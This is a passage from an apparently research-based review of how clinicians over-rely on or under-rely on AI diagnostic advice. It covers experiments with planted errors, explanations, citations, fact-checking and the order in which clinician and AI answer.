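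These definitions are much looser than the usual ones. Physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong and they would have used none. A right answer counted as aversion even when it ranked below another right answer, which may account for much of the 52.9% if the two versions of o3 tended to get the same cases right. Physicians often preferred the agentic version when it was right, but the rankings do not measure how often a physician who saw only its wrong answer would act on it.

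### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians who cannot recognise wrong AI advice when they read it might still learn from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians recruited through Prolific, an online research platform.

In the first experiment, each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly identified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Immediately after each decision, physicians saw whether the patient recovered.

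They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but on average they rated it 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

The labels looked accurate because the physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients. As a result, about 65% of that group would be expected to recover, compared with 48% of the others. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only.

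In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, although the recovery rate was the same in both groups. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was 0. They may have counted recoveries among treated patients instead of comparing recovery rates with and without the drug. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and 8 in the second.

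It is unclear how much of this had to do with AI, because no comparison group received labels from another source. In an earlier study, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025), lay participants made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not explicitly described as AI output. In the first physician experiment, participants who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

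Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors facing an unfamiliar disease can reasonably follow an existing classification, and that participants probably assumed the system had passed earlier tests. This could explain why they treated some patients more than others. It is a weaker explanation for their ratings, especially in the second experiment, where the physicians had just seen patients recover equally often without the drug.

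### What feedback can teach

Patient outcomes are noisy feedback, because patients can recover after bad advice and get worse after good advice. Telling people the correct answer is much more effective feedback, at least when an AI system is always right or always wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on people who were not selected as clinicians, the first with 123 psychology students. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers had instructed some models to argue for the right answer in the first four conversations, and others to argue for the wrong one.

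When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful models 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record gave the helpful models no advantage. Participants' reliance tended to be high from the beginning, and it fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

The same system gives clinicians both right and wrong answers. Feedback can teach them how often it is right, but not which answer to doubt next. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation they saw, and participants as a group accepted 51% of the wrong ones after that. The later cases may have been harder, so feedback did not necessarily make participants more credulous, but there is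 no sign that it helped them spot mistakes.

Feedback can also make clinicians too cautious. Strong and colleagues' review includes studies in which clinicians' trust in a system collapsed after they saw it make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range.

### Attitudes, expertise and checking

Clinicians' general attitudes towards AI seem to affect how much of its advice they accept. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found that initial attitudes guided acceptance in 10 of 11 studies. But a favourable attitude can increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to correct an initial mistake when the AI was right (a higher RAIR), but less likely to keep a correct judgement when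 the AI was wrong (a lower RSR). Persuading clinicians to trust AI could therefore reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

Studies disagree on whether clinicians with more expertise are better at telling right advice from wrong. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists distinguished the two better than physicians who read fewer X-rays. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that the difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations was 0.7 points larger among participants with more than ten years' experience. But Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate than less experienced ones.

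Expertise may help most when it lets a clinician check the advice against what she already knows. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. The suggested reason is that experts can test an explanation against their own knowledge, while novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found that advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but only among participants who had already been very confident in their own answer.

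Some advice is also harder to check. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice especially harmed diagnoses on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. How a system presents its answer may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that radiologists' diagnoses matched a language model's wrong ones in 25% to 80% of cases, depending on the format of the answer and whether its explanation was correct.

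Asking clinicians to judge whether the AI is right may not make their diagnoses more accurate. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave this task to ten physicians in Japan, who judged the AI correctly in 123 of 200 cases (62%). Their own diagnoses were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for ten control physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were right in 54% of the cases where they judged the AI correctly and 21% of those where they misjudged it. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the physicians had no new information to help them tell good advice from bad.

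## What happens to clinicians' decisions when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians make worse decisions when AI advice is wrong. In most experiments the drop is large, even among physicians who have taken a course on judging AI output critically. Researchers disagree about whether the effect is specific to AI or whether wrong information from any source would cause it.

### Physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), later published in *NEJM AI*, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians could open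 the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians named up to three plausible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Every part earned points. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

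Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians chose the right top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

The raw gaps are smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points. An adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that accounts for other influences on the scores, which can include a physician's experience or the difficulty of a case. Random allocation balances these influences only on average, so with 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily be stronger by chance. The adjustment implies that the physicians with flawed advice would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice, so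 the raw comparison understates the effect.

Even the adjusted figures understate the effect in the cases with errors, because they average over all six cases and the advice was sound in three. If the errors didn't affect performance on those three, physicians scored about 28 points lower on the flawed cases, and their top diagnosis was right about 37 points less often. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was probably larger among physicians who read a flawed recommendation.

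The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent over-reliance. It cannot show whether the training reduced it, because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. (A follow-up trial by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited physicians with AI training and added traffic-light labels to the advice.)

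### Mammograms and patient messages

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had already found a larger effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The researchers suggested a category for each mammogram but presented the suggestions as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

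| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, but the less experienced did worse when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that audited only the readings with correct suggestions would have concluded that its least experienced radiologists were nearly as good as its most experienced ones.

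In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine task, asking 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edit them as needed before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* in Medical Economics lists. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians caught this last error.

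Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. Editing is therefore weak evidence that a physician has checked the content. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, participants missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. In the survey afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

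Omissions and factual errors were about equally hard for physicians to spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on using language models to check clinical notes, reports that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught roughly a quarter to a third of each. The paper found that AI checkers are particularly poor at detecting omissions. It notes that the physicians and the AI checkers had different tasks, but an AI checker might be least useful for errors like the missed ketoacidosis.

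Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so the drafts may not have caused every mistake. Some physicians might have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis without a draft. This is less plausible for the misspelled medicine, because a physician working unaided would have had to make the same error.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

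Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who have also proposed a four-zone scheme for overseeing clinical AI, argue that Qazi and colleagues' result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician given the same wrong diagnosis by a colleague might be misled just as often. If so, the trial shows that bad advice is harmful, but not that physicians respond to it differently when it comes from a machine.

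Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so the results don't resolve this objection. A third group working without advice could have shown how much harm the flawed recommendations did compared with having no AI. A fourth group, given the same flawed recommendations under a human colleague's name, could have shown whether physicians give more weight to an error when they think a machine made it.

The group without advice matters because it helps show how much of the 28-point loss on flawed cases came from bad advice and how much came from the lack of good advice. Physicians scored about 85% with sound advice, so a 28-point loss puts them at about 57% on the flawed cases. If they would have scored 80% on their own, the bad advice lowered their score by 23 points. If they would have scored 60%, it lowered their score by only 3 points, and the other 25 came from not having good advice.

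*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If sound advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, most of their loss came from being misled. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the two trials used different cases, models and physicians.

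#### Comparisons with no advice

Other studies did measure unaided performance, and they show that wrong AI output can make clinicians perform worse than they do without AI. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed more prescribing errors with faulty alerts than with no alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

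False alarms can mislead clinicians too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI annotations. Some annotations marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false annotations.

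The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on screen. The researchers used a working system and did not plant any errors. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

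An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched sides to agree with the system. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments with AI. Even so, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI than without it.

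The 7% figure is not comparable with the much higher rates in other experiments because its denominator includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The share of harmful advice that experts followed must therefore have been higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may not have been caused by the system. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found similar rates of 6% to 11%.

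#### Comparisons with human advice

The experiment by Gaube and colleagues is the closest test of the objection. It showed physicians identical X-ray advice, attributed to either an AI or a radiologist. Radiologists performed about 40% better when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy, which supports Zwaan and colleagues.

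However, the experiment was too imprecise to show that the two labels had the same effect. Given the standard errors that Gaube and colleagues report, the results are compatible with no difference, but also with one label roughly doubling the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with the other. The experiment also had no group that worked without advice, so it cannot show how much either kind of wrong advice lowered physicians' performance.

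*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a later experiment with the same materials that did find an effect of the label. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when they thought the advice came from AI, possibly because they followed it more readily. If they would also follow wrong advice more readily under the AI label, that label would make errors more dangerous, but the experiment didn't test this because all the advice was correct.

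None of these studies included all three groups needed to answer the question: physicians given wrong advice labeled as coming from an AI, physicians given the same advice labeled as coming from a person, and physicians given no advice. Such a study would also need enough physicians to detect a modest difference between the two labels.

Even that experiment would leave out some differences between machines and colleagues. As Gaube et al. observe, physicians usually ask for a colleague's opinion after reviewing a case themselves. Software, however, can show its answer at the start and prompt them to look for evidence that supports it. Physicians can also question a colleague and hear doubt in the reply. A physician might consult a colleague on a few difficult cases a week but see AI advice on every case, so an equally persuasive AI error could reach far more patients.

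The objection therefore matters more for explaining over-reliance than for deciding whether it is dangerous. A physician can show automation bias even if she would trust a colleague just as much. But if physicians trust advice equally from either source, warning them about AI in particular would not address the cause. They would need better ways to check all advice.

### Are rare errors easier or harder to catch?

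Errors were far more common in these experiments than in current systems. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for one group in Qazi and colleagues' trial, 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set of mammograms, a quarter of Gaube and colleagues' X-rays and 22% of Biro and colleagues' messages. The best clinical AI tool in Wu and colleagues' tests made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases, not counting less serious errors.

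People can lose trust in an AI system that is often wrong and still be misled by it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a system that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three examinations before and after seeing the AI's output. Their trust in the system fell during the study, although nobody told them the correct answers, but the AI's feedback still made them less accurate when it was wrong.

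If frequent errors put people on guard, people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their study, since most of the drafts were fine and the physicians may have become less vigilant as they worked through them. The study did not vary the number of errors, so it could not test this idea.

The best evidence comes from outside medicine. Psychologists call the tendency to overlook rare targets the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data for AI systems missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. In one experiment where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them.

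Combining several labellers' judgements usually reduced mistakes, but in that experiment it did not reduce missed targets. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too. By the same reasoning, a second clinician who reviews AI advice adds little protection against rare errors if one reviewer's warning is not enough to stop the advice.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may also stay on guard only briefly after an AI makes a visible mistake. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote code for them. Sometimes the code failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they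 caught it in only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the participants were not clinicians.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people were often highly confident when they missed defects. In interviews before the experiment, regular users of AI said they checked less once a system had proved reliable. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Clinicians using a very accurate system would get few such reminders.

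Fewer errors should still cause less harm overall. Suppose physicians follow half of an AI system's errors when it is wrong in 20% of cases, and 90% when it is wrong in 2%. In 1,000 cases, they would follow 100 errors from the less accurate system and 18 from the more accurate one. If physicians already follow more than half of a system's errors, halving the errors must reduce the number they follow, even if they follow every one that remains. The main exception is when greater accuracy leads physicians to use the system for more patients or for riskier decisions.

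Clinicians may also follow real errors less often than planted ones. In the study of heart-rhythm readings that *Black Box Warning* cites, they accepted a quarter of the false computer diagnoses. That is well below the rates for planted errors in mammograms and patient messages, but clinicians may have known this software's weaknesses, because it was much older and did a narrower task.

### Experience and time pressure

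Experience usually gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, both without AI and with its false annotations. Moderately experienced readers fell between them and the inexperienced readers, dropping from 18 of 30 to 14. The study had only nine readers, so one or two unusual people could account for much of the pattern.

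The pathology experiment measured how far experts moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.51. Using a statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues estimated that an expert with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than one with less than five. Experts also moved less if they had been more confident in their unaided estimates, but more if they felt more confident while using the AI. A physician's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore a poor sign that she has checked it.

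The reason experience helps is less clear. Experienced clinicians may be more sceptical of advice in general, or they may be more likely to know the right answer already. Scepticism would also lead them to reject good advice, as the more experienced dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study did. Experience also does not reliably predict who will accept wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues found that more experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses overall, but that none of the measured personal characteristics predicted which physicians would accept all the wrong advice.

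Time pressure seems to make clinicians rely more on AI, though earlier research outside medicine found effects in both directions. Rosbach and colleagues' experts had only ten seconds for half of their images. With the time limit, their average movement towards the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54. They abandoned right answers equally often, in 19 of 280 assessments under each condition, but in those cases their estimates were wrong by an average of 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 without it.

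The experiment recorded only 19 harmful switches in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in their frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that a countdown imitates clinical work poorly, since the pressure there usually comes from the number of cases waiting. Slowing clinicians down may not be enough to protect patients, because the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case.

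## Do explanations and citations improve calibration?

Developers often add explanations and citations to AI advice so that clinicians can check it. An explanation may list the symptoms that point to a diagnosis or highlight the part of a scan that most influenced the model. A citation links the advice to a source, such as a clinical guideline. Both tend to make clinicians more willing to accept advice, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong advice.

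An explanation or citation improves calibration only if it raises clinicians' acceptance of correct advice more than their acceptance of wrong advice. If it raises both by a similar amount, clinicians only become more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct.

A study that uses only correct advice cannot distinguish better calibration from greater acceptance of advice overall. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation and acknowledges that agreeing with wrong advice would have different implications.

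### Explanations

In some studies, explanations added little even to average accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI system's prediction. When they also saw a map of the image regions behind the prediction, they were right 88.5% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

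Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that charts a patient's risk over time and lists the factors behind it. The 16 clinicians felt significantly more confident with the system but were about as accurate as without it. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the clinicians' extra confidence is not evidence of one.

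*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

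*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) was an early test of whether explanations help clinicians recognize a faulty model. Clinicians saw diagnoses from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia because a patient was old. Some also saw overlays showing that the model had relied on irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray. The biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and the overlays did not significantly reduce this effect.

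A written explanation is easier to understand than an overlay, but it may not reveal how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which sounds convincing, from a faithful one, which reflects what produced the answer. It compares the problem to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well on multiple-choice exams but will fail when the answer depends on a subtle finding in a heart tracing.

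Language models can also argue for almost any answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026, *Adjust for Trust*) had GPT-4o write an explanation supporting every possible answer, including the wrong ones, to each question in an experiment on doctors' trust. If a model can defend a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, a good argument is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. The clinician has to find a claim in the argument that she can check against the patient or her own knowledge.

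Explanations may be less likely to mislead experienced physicians than lay people. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested different AI explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department, explanations from a language model raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale.

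If both figures for lay people are percentage points measured from the same baseline, the explanations would make them more accurate on average whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time, even though its mistakes would mislead them more easily.

### Citations

Citations seem more promising, because a clinician can compare the AI's answer with an independent source. Chanda and colleagues studied this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the most relevant passages to a language model, and displays the passages that the model cites. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

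Across the 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases, but in the other six it had agreed with the physician's right answer, so its advice does not explain every harmful change.

Physicians' judgements of the passages were a useful guide to whether CORA was right. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority found at least one supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. But when physicians wrongly thought that a passage supported CORA's answer, they often gave up a correct answer of their own.

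| Physician's judgement of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported the advice, they accepted right advice more often by 43 percentage points and wrong advice more often by 57 points. In signal detection terms, they were much more willing to accept advice when they perceived support (c was about −0.6, versus about 0.9 without it) and worse at telling right advice from wrong (d′ was about 0.3, versus about 1.0).

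The figures for wrong advice are based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 35% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether perceived support caused physicians to switch, because the researchers did not vary it at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and someone already drawn to that answer may have read them more generously. Questions with misleading passages may also have been harder. Since every physician saw citations, the study cannot show whether they relied on CORA more or less appropriately than they would have without them. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these effects, in which right and wrong answers would each appear with supporting passages, passages that only match the topic, contradicting passages, or no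 passages.

No source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, but a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. For instance, a guideline recommending prompt treatment for most people with HIV would look like good support for starting the drugs today, even though it would not show that this is safe for a patient with a cryptococcal infection. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

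Clinicians may check citations less carefully in ordinary use than physicians did in the experiment. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A clinician with patients waiting may notice that an answer has citations and never open them. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised non-experts' stated trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

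However, the physicians rejected CORA's right answers more often than they over-relied on its wrong ones. In the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right, physicians rejected 61 right answers from CORA and accepted 17 wrong ones. Their final answers were right in 141 of these cases, compared with 171 if they had always followed CORA. But always following it would have replaced all 48 of their own right answers with wrong ones, and because the cases were exam questions, we can't tell how many of those changes would have harmed a patient.

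### Checking an answer claim by claim

Atomic fact-checking breaks an answer into small claims and links each one to a source, whereas a citation attached to the whole answer leaves the clinician to work out which parts it supports. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for language models that retrieve documents before answering.

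*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Atomic fact-checking raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. This was an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making the advice transparent.

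But the trial's abstract does not report results for wrong recommendations separately, so the increase in trust is not evidence of better calibration. If all the recommendations were correct, fact-checking removed a good deal of unwarranted distrust, but the trial could not have detected any increase in over-reliance. If some were wrong, judging calibration requires comparing how much trust rose for those with how much it rose for the correct ones.

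An effect of that size could matter a great deal if it also applied to wrong advice. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians' trust in right and wrong recommendations differed by only about 0.42 standard deviations. If fact-checking raised trust in all advice by 0.94, a wrong recommendation with fact-checking would seem more trustworthy than a right one without it. (This is a rough comparison, because the two studies used different clinicians, cases and ratings.)

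Fact-checking should work best when an answer contains a false statement, such as a dose that contradicts the guideline, and less well when it omits something. The advice to start HIV drugs today might break down into claims that the patient has HIV, that most people with HIV benefit from prompt treatment, and that the proposed drugs are a recommended first choice. All three could be true and correctly sourced. The danger is that the answer leaves out the exception for cryptococcal infection, so the clinician has no claim about it to check. Most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests were omissions.

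### Explanations and pauses that adapt to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried showing explanations only when a person seemed to trust the AI too little or too much. In one of their experiments, doctors recruited online diagnosed 30 fictional patients, choosing from four possible diagnoses for each. They first answered without help, then saw the advice of a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time, and gave a final answer. After each patient, the software revealed the correct diagnosis, and the doctors rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

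Clinicians' trust in the AI predicted how they treated its next piece of advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then gave some participants a supporting explanation whenever their trust was 4 or lower. Others saw a counter-explanation, giving reasons the AI might be wrong, whenever their trust was above 8. Across the experiment with doctors and two similar ones with lay people, supporting explanations at low trust reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and counter-explanations at high trust reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%.

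Both adaptive explanations also reduced the sum of the two error rates, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. That sum falls only when the gap between acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice widens, so the adaptive explanations improved calibration by this measure. Supporting explanations that appeared every time did not work as well and made doctors' final decisions less accurate.

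These results are encouraging, but they come from only 20 doctors in each group. The main comparisons also used only the moments when trust was low or high. Trust changed during the experiment, partly in response to the explanations, so the people compared at those moments may have differed between groups despite random allocation. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw a supporting explanation, and the delay itself may have contributed to the benefit.

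The method would be hard to use in a clinic, where nobody reveals the correct diagnosis after each case and few clinicians would want to keep rating their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason instead tried to estimate trust from the interaction itself, such as from how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

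A simpler idea is to make people pause. In another experiment, lay people answering school science questions had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's advice whenever their trust was above 8. This reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice when trust was low, did not noticeably help. The researchers did not test either delay on doctors, and a pause cannot give doctors knowledge they lack.

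### Should the clinician or the AI answer first?

A clinician who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In Xu and colleagues' study, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. Columbia DBMI reports that this happened even among physicians, and that deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. Physicians' resistance to wrong explanations may therefore depend on forming their own opinion beforehand.

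A randomised trial found no overall advantage in having physicians answer before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. One group saw the AI's opinion first. Physicians in the other group wrote their own answers, gave them to the AI with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the system could summarise where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

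Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians went first. The second group's initial answers averaged 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points, where positive values favour the AI going first). However, physicians scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient's care, when the AI went first, a statistically significant difference.

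These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding. The AI alone scored 87% and unaided physicians scored 75%, so deferring to the AI would usually have raised the physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their trial does not show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. Some advice did seem to mislead physicians who had answered first. After they saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of that group's cases).

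Letting the physician answer first also sometimes biased the AI towards her diagnoses, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where she had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had. A physician with the wrong diagnosis could therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it was only repeating her mistake. The simplest remedy would be to have the AI analyse the case without seeing the physician's answer, and to hide its advice until she has recorded that answer.

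## Which tiered oversight schemes have been proposed?

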